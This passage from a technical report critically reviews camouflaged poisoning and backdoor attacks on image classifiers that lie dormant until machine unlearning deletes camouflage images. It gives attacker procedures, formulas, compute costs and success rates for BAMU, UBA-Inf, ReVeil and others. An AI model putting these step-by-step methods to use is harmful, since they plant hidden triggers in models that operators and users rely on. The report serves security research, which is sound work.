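An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture has to make the images on one network and hope that they work on another. Di and colleagues found that the camouflaged attack can carry over to a different architecture, but they ran just three trials for each pair. For poisoning alone, Geiping and colleagues ran 100 trials with a pixel limit of 8. Poison made on a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials against another ResNet-18, 36% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG-11. When they made the poison on six networks at once, two of each architecture,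 the rate against VGG-11 rose to 35%. A mismatch can hurt the camouflaged attack more, since both the poison and the camouflage have to carry over.

The attack extends to several targets by summing their losses, but it gets much weaker. Di and colleagues report the following rates per target with the budgets held at 1% each.

| Number of targets | Poisoning success | Camouflaging success, where poisoning succeeded | Both succeeded | Expected number of working targets |
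|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 40% | 28% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 36% | 33% | 12% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 21% | 15% | 3% | 0.3 |

They describe these as a limited number of experiments and don't report how many seeds they used. In ordinary poisoning, Geiping and colleagues found that spreading a fixed budget over more targets produced more errors in total, with an average of 0.9 for one target, 1.3 for two and 1.45 for four. With camouflage that gain disappears, and the attacker does best by targeting one picture.

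Di and colleagues also made the planted images with Bullseye Polytope instead of gradient matching. This method alters images until a network represents them internally much as it represents the target. They tested it on a victim who retrains only the last layer of an already trained network. The gradient of that layer is proportional to the internal representation, so similar representations produce similar gradients. Over ten seeds, poisoning succeeded in 90% of trials. Camouflaging succeeded in 67% of those successful trials with a camouflage budget listed as 5, and in 78% with a budget of 10, so both steps succeeded in 60% and 70% of all trials. The paper gives no unit for these budgets.

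That setting is much easier than full training. When Geiping and colleagues used the Bullseye objective against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, it succeeded in 3.75% of trials, compared with 90% for gradient matching. As Di and colleagues say, other poisoning methods can serve the same purpose in their attack, but the choice depends heavily on how the victim trains the model.

### Would ten attempts make a weak attack reliable?

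Di and colleagues argue that low success rates are no real obstacle, because the attacker can repeat the attack privately and deploy a version that worked. Ten attempts, they write, would raise a 20% success rate to about 90%. The arithmetic is correct if the attempts are independent. Each fails with probability 0.8, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89.$$

Independence is the weak point. The 20% is an average over seeds, and a new seed brings a new target as well as new planted images. An attacker who wants one particular politician's picture misclassified can't exchange it for an easier one. The victim's training also involves chance, through the starting parameters and the order of the data, and the attacker doesn't control that either. The same 20% could arise in very different ways:

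| Reason the attack succeeds 20% of the time | Chance that the best of ten attempts works on the victim |
|---|---|
| One set of planted images in five always works, and the rest never do | 89% |
| One target in five always works, and the rest never do | 20% |
| Every set of planted images works in 20% of training runs | 20% |

In the last case, the attacker will probably see the attack succeed in their own tests, but only by luck, and the victim's training run may turn out differently. Repetition helps only to the extent that success depends on the planted images. Geiping and colleagues report that in practice success varies with the target, the pair of classes and the training run.

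The attack's success depends strongly on the target image and the wrong label. Xu and colleagues used gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes, paired each with all nine wrong labels, and ran each of the resulting 900 attacks eight times. The average success rate was 79%. If every attack had had that same chance in every trial, about 15% would have succeeded all eight times and about 1% fewer than four times. Instead, 59% succeeded all eight times and 17% fewer than four times. The trials varied the network's starting parameters, and different planted images might still make some of the hard cases succeed. But a target with a 5% chance per attempt would have only a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

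Larger poison budgets helped only a little. For the ten hardest targets in one test, increasing the budget from 1% to 3% or 5% raised the success rate from 64% to between 71% and 73%. The ten easiest targets reached 70% with a budget of 0.1%.

Xu and colleagues could also estimate how hard a target would be to attack without attacking it. They trained many clean networks and recorded how often each one classified the picture correctly during training. For aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the most consistently recognised pictures and 94% of the time on the least. These attacks did not use camouflage. A picture that clean networks usually misclassify is an easy target for ordinary poisoning, but a camouflaged model has to classify it correctly. The most promising targets for a camouflaged attack are therefore probably pictures that a clean network classifies correctly but without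 much certainty.

The attacker can also raise the success rate by choosing which wrong label the model should assign. For pictures of ships, the average success rate ranged from 67% for the hardest label to 93% for the easiest. The attacker has no such choice in the moderation example, where "safe" is the only wrong label.

The attacker has only one chance to add images to the victim's training set, so they have to identify a working version beforehand. To do this, they train surrogate models with and without the camouflage, which requires data and an architecture similar to the victim's. The computing time is modest for a dataset like CIFAR-10. Di and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to make each of the two sets of images and 45 minutes for each training run, so one complete attempt takes about four and a half hours and ten take just under two days. Because a single success may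 be luck, a careful attacker would also retrain on each candidate several times and keep the one that works most consistently. Four extra pairs of training runs for each of ten candidates would add 60 hours.

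## Hiding a backdoor trigger

An attacker has more to hide with a backdoor than with a single misclassified picture, because the camouflage has to keep the trigger from working on any picture, including ones the attacker has never seen.

### Teaching the model to ignore the trigger

Basic camouflage is simpler to make for a backdoor attack than for targeted poisoning. In a standard backdoor, the poison points teach the model to associate the trigger with the attacker's label. The camouflage points also carry the trigger but keep their true labels, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger when classifying an image.

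A short calculation gives a yardstick for how well this should work. Suppose the training data contain $P$ poison points and $C$ camouflage points, and imagine a model that could see only whether an image has the trigger. Under cross-entropy loss, its best prediction for a triggered image would give the attacker's label a probability of

$$\frac{P}{P+C}=\frac{1}{1+r},$$

where $r=C/P$ is the camouflage ratio. That is 50% at a ratio of 1 and about 17% at a ratio of 5.

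A real classifier also uses the rest of the image, which helps the camouflage. A dog with the trigger and the label "dog" fits what the model has learned from thousands of clean dogs, while the same picture labelled "airplane" contradicts it. A large network can memorise a few hundred of these mislabelled images as exceptions and still classify new triggered images correctly. Without camouflage, the network can fit the mislabelled images much more easily by learning the rule "trigger means airplane".

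Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, tried hiding both an error on a single input and a backdoor trigger. For the single-input error, they made slightly noisy copies of one image, giving five copies the wrong label and 15 (ten on CIFAR-10) the true one. All the copies lie in a small region around the original, so the two sets train the model to give that region different labels. In the dormant phase, the attack success rate was 0% on all four datasets, both for the original image and for 50 new noisy copies. To hide a trigger, they needed 100 to 600 camouflage points, and the success rate never quite reached zero.

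Their one-input attack takes far less work than gradient matching, but it isn't clean-label. It also leaves near-identical images with two different labels in the training data. A filter for exact duplicates would miss them because the noise differs from copy to copy, but a search for near-duplicates could find them.

### Correct labels on triggered images

The simplest way to hide a trigger is the one that Zhang and colleagues used, which later papers call BAMU. The attacker needs some images, a trigger and a target label, but no surrogate model. The trigger is a small white square in the bottom right corner, where most of the images show only background. The attacker adds it to an image $x$ with

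$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\alpha\delta,$$

where $m$ is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, $\delta$ is the pattern, $\alpha$ is its strength, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Poison images get the attacker's label. Camouflage images get their true label and a stronger version of the trigger. Zhang and colleagues found that a stronger trigger makes the camouflage more effective, presumably because a model that has learned to ignore a bright square will also ignore a fainter one. However, they list only one strength per dataset, so the size of this effect is unclear.

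| Dataset | Poison points | Camouflage points | Camouflage ratio | Attack success rate, dormant phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50 | 150 | 3 | 4.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 50 | 100 | 2 | 1.9% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 300 | 600 | 2 | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.5% |

Clean accuracy fell by only 0.15 points on average. The results give little support to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that more complex datasets need more camouflage. MNIST needed more than Fashion-MNIST, and GTSRB more than CIFAR-10, even though the classifier was more accurate on MNIST and GTSRB. Zhang and colleagues also say that pushing the attack success rate below about 5% on those two datasets would take much more camouflage, which the attacker would later have to get deleted.

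Unlike in the label-flipping attack on the linear classifier, the images the attacker asks to delete look correctly labelled, while the poison images that stay are mislabelled. Removing mislabelled images before training therefore removes the poison and leaves only harmless camouflage.

### Adjusting the camouflage with influence functions

According to Huang and colleagues, camouflage images with correct labels sometimes leave the backdoor visible in the dormant phase, and deleting them sometimes fails to restore it properly. Their attack, UBA-Inf, starts with the same kind of images and slightly alters their pixels to strengthen their effect.

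UBA-Inf is based on a defence against backdoors. Some defenders who suspect a backdoor reconstruct its trigger, add it to correctly labelled images and train the model a little further on them, which weakens the backdoor. In UBA-Inf, the attacker puts images of this kind into the training data and later has them deleted.

The attacker chooses the pixel changes using influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how changing one training example would change the trained model's loss on another. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Retraining the model for every possible change would be exact but far too slow, so the method uses derivatives at the model's current parameters.

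Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters after training on $n$ points, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, known as the Hessian. It measures how strongly the training data resist a move away from $\hat\theta$ in each direction. If a training point $z$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the parameters shift at the rate

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

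Deleting $z$ amounts to changing its weight by $-1/n$. The estimated change in the loss on another example $z'$ is therefore

$$\frac1n\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z',\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

In a small example, a model consists of one number $\theta$, fitted to ten values with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-a)^2$ for each value $a$. The best fit is the mean, say 5, and $H$ is 1. If one of the values is 14, its gradient is $5-14=-9$, and the formula estimates that deleting it would lower $\theta$ by 0.9. The true change is 1, because the other nine values average 4. The estimate is too small because $H$ still includes the curvature of the deleted point's loss.

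UBA-Inf needs the version for altering an image rather than deleting it. Leaving out the factor $1/n$, the influence of the pixels of $z$ on the loss at $z'$ is

$$I(z,z')=-\nabla_\theta \ell(z',\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor gives each pixel's effect on the gradient of $z$. The factor $-H^{-1}$ turns a change in that gradient into a shift of the trained parameters, and the first factor turns that shift into a change in the loss on $z'$. The result is one number per pixel. If it is positive, brightening that pixel should raise the loss on $z'$.

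In UBA-Inf, $z$ is a camouflage image and $z'$ is a poison image with the attacker's label. Raising the loss on the poison images makes the model less likely to follow the trigger. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Take images from outside the target class, add the trigger and keep the true labels.
2. Train the final layers of a surrogate model on clean images, the poison and the current camouflage.
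3. For each camouflage image, compute the influence of its pixels on the loss of the poison images, averaged over all of them. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises this loss, and trim any change that exceeds a tight limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the improved camouflage.

The method doesn't depend on a particular trigger. Huang and colleagues combined it with four existing backdoor attacks, two of them clean-label.

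The derivation of these estimates assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss and that the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits. They also used the pixel formula to alter training images so that a neural network misclassified chosen test images, which is close to what UBA-Inf does.

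Later evaluations are less favourable for deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that the estimates are fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that the estimates are highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining and tend to miss the joint effect of groups of examples. Both weaknesses matter here because the victim trains a different network from scratch on hundreds of camouflage images at once. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists two main sources of error: the formula describes a model that continues training from its final parameters rather than one retrained from scratch, and networks rarely train all the way to a minimum.

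UBA-Inf can tolerate much of this error because it uses only the sign of each pixel's influence, not the size. The attacker also trains only the surrogate's final layers, which may help. Training a single final layer under cross-entropy is a convex problem, so the theory fits it better than it fits a whole network.

Huang and colleagues compared their attack with their own version of BAMU, using equal numbers of planted images. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs with many more classes than CIFAR-10.

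| Dataset | Dormant attack success rate, BAMU | Dormant attack success rate, UBA-Inf |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.7% | 21.9% |
| MNIST | 90.1% | 29.4% |
| GTSRB | 28.4% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.0% | 16.6% |

Huang and colleagues describe the improvement as at least ten points, but on GTSRB it is about six. Their results for BAMU are also much worse than those its inventors published. On MNIST the rate was 90.1%, compared with 4.8% in the original paper, although the camouflage ratio was similar (2.5 rather than 3). The networks, the number of planted images and the details of the trigger differed, and any of these could have affected the result. Huang and colleagues didn't test UBA-Inf with the influence step switched off, so the comparison with BAMU is the best available evidence that the step helps, but it gives little indication of how much.

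A low rate in the dormant phase can come from a weak backdoor rather than good camouflage. With one of the clean-label triggers on GTSRB, UBA-Inf's dormant rate was 0.02%, but the backdoor barely worked even after the deletion.

### Adding random noise

ReVeil does without the surrogate model and the optimisation. The attacker takes an image $x$, adds the trigger $\Delta$, then adds random noise $\eta$ and keeps the true label:

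$$m=(x+\Delta)+\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise is independent for each pixel value, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Alam and colleagues reason that the trigger now appears with conflicting labels, depending on whether noise is present, so the model relies on it less. They checked this with heatmaps of the image regions that most affect a prediction. In an ordinary backdoored model, the heat was concentrated on the trigger. When they added as many noisy, correctly labelled images as there were poison images, the heat spread over the rest of the image.

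That test can't separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the true labels. The test of different noise levels is more informative. It used CIFAR-10, a BadNets-type patch trigger and a camouflage ratio of 5.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Attack success rate, dormant phase |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33.6% |
| 0.01 | 18.2% |
| 0.001 | 17.7% |
| 0.0001 | 18.2% |
| 0.00001 | 20.6% |

The best noise level was 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, this is about a quarter of one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale, and saving the image in an ordinary format would round away the noise in about 95% of the pixel values. At the lowest level there is practically no noise, yet the rate was only three points higher. The true labels must therefore account for nearly all of the suppression, so ReVeil is in practice very close to BAMU.

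Heavy noise makes the camouflage less effective. Alam and colleagues attribute this to the model overfitting to irrelevant details. Visible grain may also let the model distinguish camouflage images from poison images. The model could then learn to ignore the trigger only in grainy images, so the backdoor would still work on the attacker's later inputs, which have no added noise.

ReVeil worked with four kinds of trigger, from a small checkerboard patch to a slight warping of the whole image. Without camouflage, the average success rate was between 96% and 99% on each of the four datasets. At a camouflage-to-poison ratio of 5, it fell to 17.9% on CIFAR-10, 6.6% on GTSRB, 9.2% on CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and 11.6% on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.3 points on average. The warping trigger caused the largest loss because it needed so much poison that the camouflage came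 to half the size of the clean dataset.

### Learning the trigger and the camouflage together

Zhao and colleagues require every planted image, including the poison, to have its true label. The poison points are therefore images from the target class with the trigger added. The model can classify them without using the trigger, so training pushes it less strongly towards learning the backdoor. With this kind of poison alone, the attack success rate was about 61% rather than nearly 100%. The camouflage points are images from other classes with the trigger and another small alteration added.

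One neural network makes the trigger and another makes the camouflage. Each network, called a generator, takes an image and produces pixel changes specific to that image rather than a fixed pattern. A filter removes fine detail from both sets of changes so that they look smooth.

The trigger generator has four goals, each with its own loss term:

- Before the deletion, the model should give triggered images their true labels.
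- After the deletion, it should give them the attacker's label.
- The pixel changes should be small.
- A model trained on clean data should classify triggered images correctly.

Small pixel changes can fool many ordinary classifiers without any poisoning. The last goal stops a generator from learning to produce such changes instead of a trigger that needs the backdoor.

The camouflage generator learns mainly from the gradient-opposing loss. Take an image $x$ with true label $y$, and let $y_t$ be the target label. Let $x^d$ be the image with only the trigger, and $c$ the finished camouflage image made from it. The attacker computes two gradients on a surrogate model in its dormant state:

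$$g_{bd}=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(x^d,\theta),\,y_t\big),\qquad g_c=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(c,\theta),\,y\big).$$

Training on the triggered image with the attacker's label would strengthen the backdoor, and $g_{bd}$ is the gradient for that. The other gradient, $g_c$, is the one the camouflage image actually contributes. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{opp}=1+\frac{\langle g_c,\,g_{bd}\rangle}{\lVert g_c\rVert\,\lVert g_{bd}\rVert}.$$

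The camouflage loss is the cosine loss from gradient matching with the sign of the cosine reversed. It is zero when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so each training step on the camouflage counteracts the backdoor.

The true label already provides part of the opposition, which leaves the rest to the generator. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the image shows a dog and the target label is "airplane". As with the deer in the previous section, the slope for each class score is the model's probability for that class, with 1 subtracted if the class is the label. If the model gives $x^d$ and $c$ the same probabilities, the cosine between the two sets of slopes is as follows:

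| Main rival to "dog" | Dog | Airplane | Cat | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.41 |

In the first row, training on the true label mostly lowers the score for "airplane", the target class, as the attacker wants. In the second row, it mostly lowers the score for "cat", which does little to weaken the backdoor. The generator can reduce the loss by altering the image so that training mostly lowers the target class's score.

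For the weights of the network's last layer, the full cosine is this number multiplied by the cosine between the network's internal representations of the two images, so the opposition is strongest when those representations are similar. This is a good reason to compare $c$ with a triggered version of the same picture, as Zhao and colleagues do. Differences in class and content between $c$ and a poison image would obscure the direction they want to oppose.

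The camouflage image still contains the trigger, so a backdoored model may partly associate it with the target class. To counter this, a second term, the margin loss, requires a reference model to score the image's true class above the target class by a fixed margin. The attacker trains this reference model on the poison without camouflage. Two further terms keep the camouflage correctly classified and its pixel changes small.

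The attacker trains both generators in rounds. In each round, the attacker uses the current generators to produce poison and camouflage, trains a surrogate on the mixture, and then simulates deleting some of the camouflage. The attacker uses the resulting dormant and activated models to improve both generators. The trigger and the camouflage can therefore adapt to each other, whereas Di and colleagues finish the poison before they start on the camouflage, and UBA-Inf takes the trigger as given.

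Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the method to measure their contributions on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Attack success rate, dormant phase |
|---|---|
| Full method | 12.7% |
| Without the activation loss (the trigger generator's second goal) | 23.5% |
| Without the gradient-opposing and margin losses | 25.5% |
| Without the camouflage generator | 61.7% |

The last figure is close to the 60.7% the researchers measured in a separate run without camouflage. Adding camouflage without the two losses lowered the rate by 36 points, and the two losses together lowered it by another 13. About three quarters of the suppression therefore comes from triggered images with true labels, much as in ReVeil. The researchers removed the two losses only as a pair, so the test doesn't show how much gradient opposition and the margin each contribute. The activation loss concerns the model after the deletion,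 and they don't explain why removing it nearly doubled the rate before the deletion.

In the control runs, a model trained only on clean data gave the target label to 3.9% of triggered images, so the trigger itself causes some errors. This is a better baseline than the rough 1% estimated earlier for a clean model. The camouflaged model's rate of 12.7% is about nine percentage points above the 3.9% baseline.

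### How suppression depends on the amount of camouflage

Huang and colleagues made the most detailed measurements. They trained CIFAR-10 models with 25 combinations of poison and camouflage, using UBA-Inf with a BadNets patch. The table gives the attack success rate in the dormant phase.

| Poison points | 200 camouflage points | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
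| 400 | 17.8% | 8.7% | 5.2% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| 600 | 21.9% | 10.8% | 11.5% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| 800 | 29.0% | 18.5% | 10.8% | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 31.1% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 12.4% | 10.7% |

The first few hundred camouflage points account for most of the drop in the rate. With 1,000 poison points, going from 200 to 400 camouflage points lowered the rate by 12 percentage points, while going from 800 to 1,000 lowered it by less than two. In a few places the rate rises slightly with more camouflage, which suggests differences of a percentage point or so are noise.

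The camouflage ratio explains much, but not all, of the pattern. At a ratio of 1, the rate was 6.1% with 200 poison points and 200 camouflage points, and between 8.7% and 11.5% with more of each. Less poison is easier to hide, as in the tests of targeted poisoning.

Huang and colleagues present a ratio of 0.25 camouflage points per poison point as sufficient, but the table shows that with 200 camouflage points and 800 poison points, 29% of triggered images still received the attacker's label. The researchers accept this rate because a common detector usually misses backdoors with rates below 30%. But an operator who happened to test some triggered images would easily notice the errors.

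ReVeil needs more camouflage for a similar result. With the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 63.4% at a ratio of 1 to 17.7% at a ratio of 5. With the other three triggers, it fell from 52–53% to 17–19%. These rates are close to the 50% and 17% expected of a model that bases its prediction only on the trigger. The match may be a coincidence, since the average rates at a ratio of 5 were well below 17% on ReVeil's other three datasets.

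The next table compares results for patch triggers on CIFAR-10.

| Attack and tester | Camouflage ratio | Yardstick | Attack success rate, dormant phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMU, Zhang and colleagues | 0.33 | 75% | 0.5% |
| BAMU, Huang and colleagues | 0.33 | 75% | 36.7% |
| UBA-Inf, Huang and colleagues | 0.33 | 75% | 21.9% |
| UBA-Inf, Huang and colleagues (600 of each) | 1 | 50% | 11.5% |
| ReVeil, Alam and colleagues | 1 | 50% | 63.4% |
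| ReVeil, Alam and colleagues | 5 | 17% | 17.7% |

The first two rows use the same basic method at the same ratio, but their rates differ by 36 points, which is more than the gap between BAMU and UBA-Inf in the same laboratory. The network, training procedure and trigger strength evidently matter at least as much as how the attacker makes the camouflage, so ranking attacks across papers would mean little.

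For the clean-label attack, Zhao and colleagues kept the poison at 1% of the data and varied the camouflage:

| Camouflage ratio | Attack success rate, dormant phase | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.1% | 93.4% |
| 1 | 30.8% | 93.2% |
| 2 | 21.8% | 93.3% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 93.4% |

Here each further unit of the ratio lowered the rate by about nine points across the whole range, so a ratio above 3 might well hide the trigger better still. The rate must level off eventually, since it can hardly fall far below the clean model's 3.9%.

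They also compared their attack with others at a fixed budget, with every label correct. UBA-Inf, adapted to these rules, had a dormant rate of 17.4%. For Sleeper Agent, an existing clean-label backdoor, they made simple camouflage by adding random noise to triggered images, and the rate was 42.8%. Optimised camouflage therefore seems to have a clearer advantage when the poison is clean-label, though the attacks' triggers also differed.

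If the operator deletes half of the camouflage and retrains from scratch, the result is the same as training with half as much to begin with, so experiments with partial deletion also give figures for smaller amounts of camouflage. The first column of results averages the four datasets that Zhang and colleagues used for BAMU. The second is for UBA-Inf on CIFAR-10, with 600 poison points and 200 camouflage points before deletion.

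| Share of the camouflage left | BAMU, average | UBA-Inf, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.1% | 21.9% |
| 50% | 12.7% | 32.8% |
| 20% | 42.4% | 70.6% |
| 10% | 60.6% | 86.9% |

Deleting the first half of the camouflage raised the rate by only about ten points in both cases. In the UBA-Inf test, even the last 20 camouflage images had some effect against 600 poison images, since the rate reached 100% only when they were deleted too. An operator who retrains from scratch therefore has to delete well over half of the camouflage before the trigger works on most images.

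## Which deletion methods activate the attack

Perfectly deleting the camouflage leaves the operator, by definition, with a model trained on only the clean data and the poison. Operators who find perfect deletion too expensive use approximate methods, which can leave some of the camouflage's influence in the model or remove more than that influence.

### Full retraining

Retraining from scratch on the remaining data is the simplest way to completely remove the deleted data's influence. None of the camouflage is left, so it no longer matters how the attacker made it. The attack activates if the poison would have worked by itself.

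Huang and colleagues combined UBA-Inf with four triggers: a small patch, a faint picture blended over the whole image, and two clean-label triggers, one using a patch and the other a pattern of stripes. The table gives the attack success rate before and after they deleted the camouflage and retrained the model.

| Dataset | Patch | Blended picture | Clean-label patch | Clean-label stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
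| CIFAR-10 | 21.9% → 100% | 23.5% → 91.7% | 21.6% → 91.8% | 8.6% → 89.6% |
| MNIST | 29.4% → 100% | 24.8% → 100% | 0.1% → 99.3% | 0.2% → 99.7% |
| GTSRB | 22.2% → 99.9% | 20.6% → 96.4% | 0.02% → 5.2% | 2.8% → 79.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 16.6% → 92.3% | 19.0% → 90.0% | 2.2% → 28.1% | 10.4% → 90.7% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.6 points in every case. The clean-label patch failed on GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the limits of that trigger. The number of poison points may also have mattered. Clean-label poison has to come from the target class, and each of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes makes up only 0.5% of the data. The attacker used 0.5% poison there, which is a whole class, compared with 6% on CIFAR-10. But the small amount of poison can't fully explain the failure, because the stripes worked on Tiny-ImageNet with the same 0.5%.

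### Retraining only part of the model

SISA makes retraining cheaper by training a separate sub-model on each shard of the data. Zhang and colleagues describe the rest of the procedure:

1. Within a shard, the operator adds the data in slices, one after another, and saves the parameters before each new slice.
2. To classify an input, the sub-models vote.
3. To delete an example, the operator goes back to the parameters saved before its slice and retrains that one sub-model from there, without the example.

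Sharding and slicing avoid much of the retraining when a single photograph is deleted, but little of it when the camouflage points of an attack are deleted. Suppose an operator splits the data into five shards of ten slices each, and 200 camouflage points are spread over them at random. The chance that the first slice of a given shard contains none of them is $0.98^{200}$, or about 2%, so the operator would have to retrain nearly everything.

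Each sub-model also trains on only a fraction of the planted points. Zhang and colleagues report that sharding exponentially increases the number of points the attacker needs, while slicing makes little difference. Their attack on a single input used five poison copies. If an operator had spread these over five shards at random, about a third of the sub-models would have received none.

The increase was smaller in Huang and colleagues' tests. For the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, they raised the planted share of the data from 1.6% with full retraining to 3.0% with five shards, and the success rate after deletion was still 99.9%. On MNIST they kept the planted share the same, and both clean-label triggers became much less effective. The patch's success rate fell from 99.3% with full retraining to 73.5% with three shards and 54.0% with five, while the stripes' success rate fell from 99.7% to 65.4%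 and then 34.7%.

Alam and colleagues tested ReVeil on a version of SISA they call naive. Averaged over the four triggers, the attack's success rate rose from 17.89% before deletion to 99.31% after it on CIFAR-10, and to between 94% and 96% on the other three datasets. All four results are within two percentage points of what the same poison achieved without camouflage, as expected from the definition of perfect deletion.

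With the warping trigger, clean accuracy after deletion was about 3.5 points lower than for a model trained on the same poison without camouflage. Alam and colleagues suggest that the large amount of poison caused this gap, but both models had the same amount, so it more likely comes from how the team carried out the deletion.

### Three ways to adjust the existing parameters

Amnesiac Unlearning relies on the fact that training is a long series of small changes. If the model starts at $\theta_0$ and batch $b$ changes the parameters by $\Delta_b$, the final parameters are $\theta_0+\sum_b\Delta_b$. The operator saves every change, along with a record of which examples were in each batch. To delete a set of examples $D$, the operator subtracts the change from every batch that contained any of them:

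$$\theta_u=\theta_0+\sum_{b\ \text{without}\ D}\Delta_b.$$

The operator then trains for a few more passes over the remaining data to repair the damage. The damage can be extensive, because subtracting a batch removes the effect of everything in it. With 1% camouflage and batches of 100 images, about 63% of batches ($1-0.99^{100}$) contain at least one camouflage point. The operator would undo most of the training, including most of what the model had learned from the poison. The final passes matter for the attack because they train the model on the poison again, this time without the camouflage.

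Di and colleagues tried the method on their targeted attack with CIFAR-10. Poisoning succeeded in two of five trials, and camouflaging succeeded in both of those. Five trials are too few to compare this result with the 67% they achieved with full retraining at one of the same budgets. Clean accuracy was 91% for the clean model and about 76% after the deletion. However, they also report unexpectedly low accuracies of 72% and 77% for the camouflaged models, before anything was deleted, so the deletion can't explain the whole loss. Each experiment needed about 200 gigabytes of memory.

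First-order unlearning uses only gradients at the current parameters. Huang and colleagues call their version GBU, for gradient-based unlearning. For each deleted example $z$, the operator makes an altered copy $\tilde z$ and computes

$$\theta_u=\hat\theta-\eta\Big[\sum \nabla_\theta\ell(\tilde z,\hat\theta)-\sum \nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta)\Big].$$

The update moves the model towards fitting the copies and away from fitting the originals. The operator chooses the step size, or unlearning rate, $\eta$. Zhao and colleagues describe a simpler version without copies, called gradient ascent, which only raises the loss on the deleted examples.

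PUMA uses the influence functions that UBA-Inf also relies on. The operator estimates how the parameters would shift if the deleted examples lost their weight in training. The operator then gives the remaining examples new weights, chosen to compensate for the damage to the model's performance, and applies the combined shift. In the notation of the previous section, the update has roughly the form

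$$\theta_u=\hat\theta+\frac{\eta}{n}H^{-1}\Big[\sum_{\text{deleted}}\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta)-\sum_{\text{kept}}w_z\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\hat\theta)\Big],$$

where $w_z$ is the extra weight on a kept example. PUMA needs the original training data for this, while first-order unlearning can work with the deleted examples alone.

### Where the camouflage still matters

Huang and colleagues applied these updates to UBA-Inf and to their own version of the simpler BAMU. The table gives attack success rates for the patch trigger and leaves out MNIST, where BAMU was already active before the deletion.

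| Dataset | Attack | Dormant phase | After full retraining | After PUMA | After first-order unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | UBA-Inf | 21.9% | 100% | 80.4% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | BAMU | 36.7% | 100% | 50.1% | 52.5% |
| GTSRB | UBA-Inf | 22.2% | 99.9% | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| GTSRB | BAMU | 28.4% | 99.6% | 64.1% | 59.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | UBA-Inf | 16.6% | 92.3% | 71.7% | 64.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BAMU | 38.0% | 88.7% | 56.2% | 47.2% |

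After full retraining the two attacks are nearly equal, but after the approximate updates UBA-Inf is ahead by 15 to 31 points. This is probably because the deleted images determine the direction of an approximate update. Training on UBA-Inf's optimised camouflage raises the loss on the poison images, which helps to hide the trigger. An update that reverses this effect should lower that loss and so strengthen the backdoor.

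Every approximate update in the table produced a weaker backdoor than retraining did. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack's success rates were 72% and 64%, and clean accuracy fell by more than five points, although Huang and colleagues write that success rose above 80% in all cases and that clean accuracy fell by less than four points. Adding second derivatives to the first-order method changed little, with success rates between 69% and 89%.

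The attack's success also depends on the unlearning rate, which the operator chooses. To find a reasonable limit, Huang and colleagues deleted ordinary images at different unlearning rates and measured the loss of clean accuracy. With PUMA at the highest rate they considered acceptable, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time after the camouflage was deleted. With first-order unlearning at a rate that hardly affected clean accuracy, it succeeded about 70% of the time. An operator who cautiously chose a lower rate might activate the backdoor only partly.

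### Must a good approximation activate the attack?

Di and colleagues expect their attack to work against any approximate deletion method with a proven guarantee, since such a method must produce nearly the same model as retraining. Alam and colleagues expect the same for ReVeil, although they tested only exact deletion.

The probability guarantee given at the start of this report makes the argument precise. Let $T$ be the set of all models that make the planted error, $R$ the retrained model and $U$ the model after approximate unlearning. If the guarantee covers the whole set of deleted points, it implies

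$$P(U\in T)\ \ge\ e^{-\varepsilon}\big(P(R\in T)-\delta\big).$$

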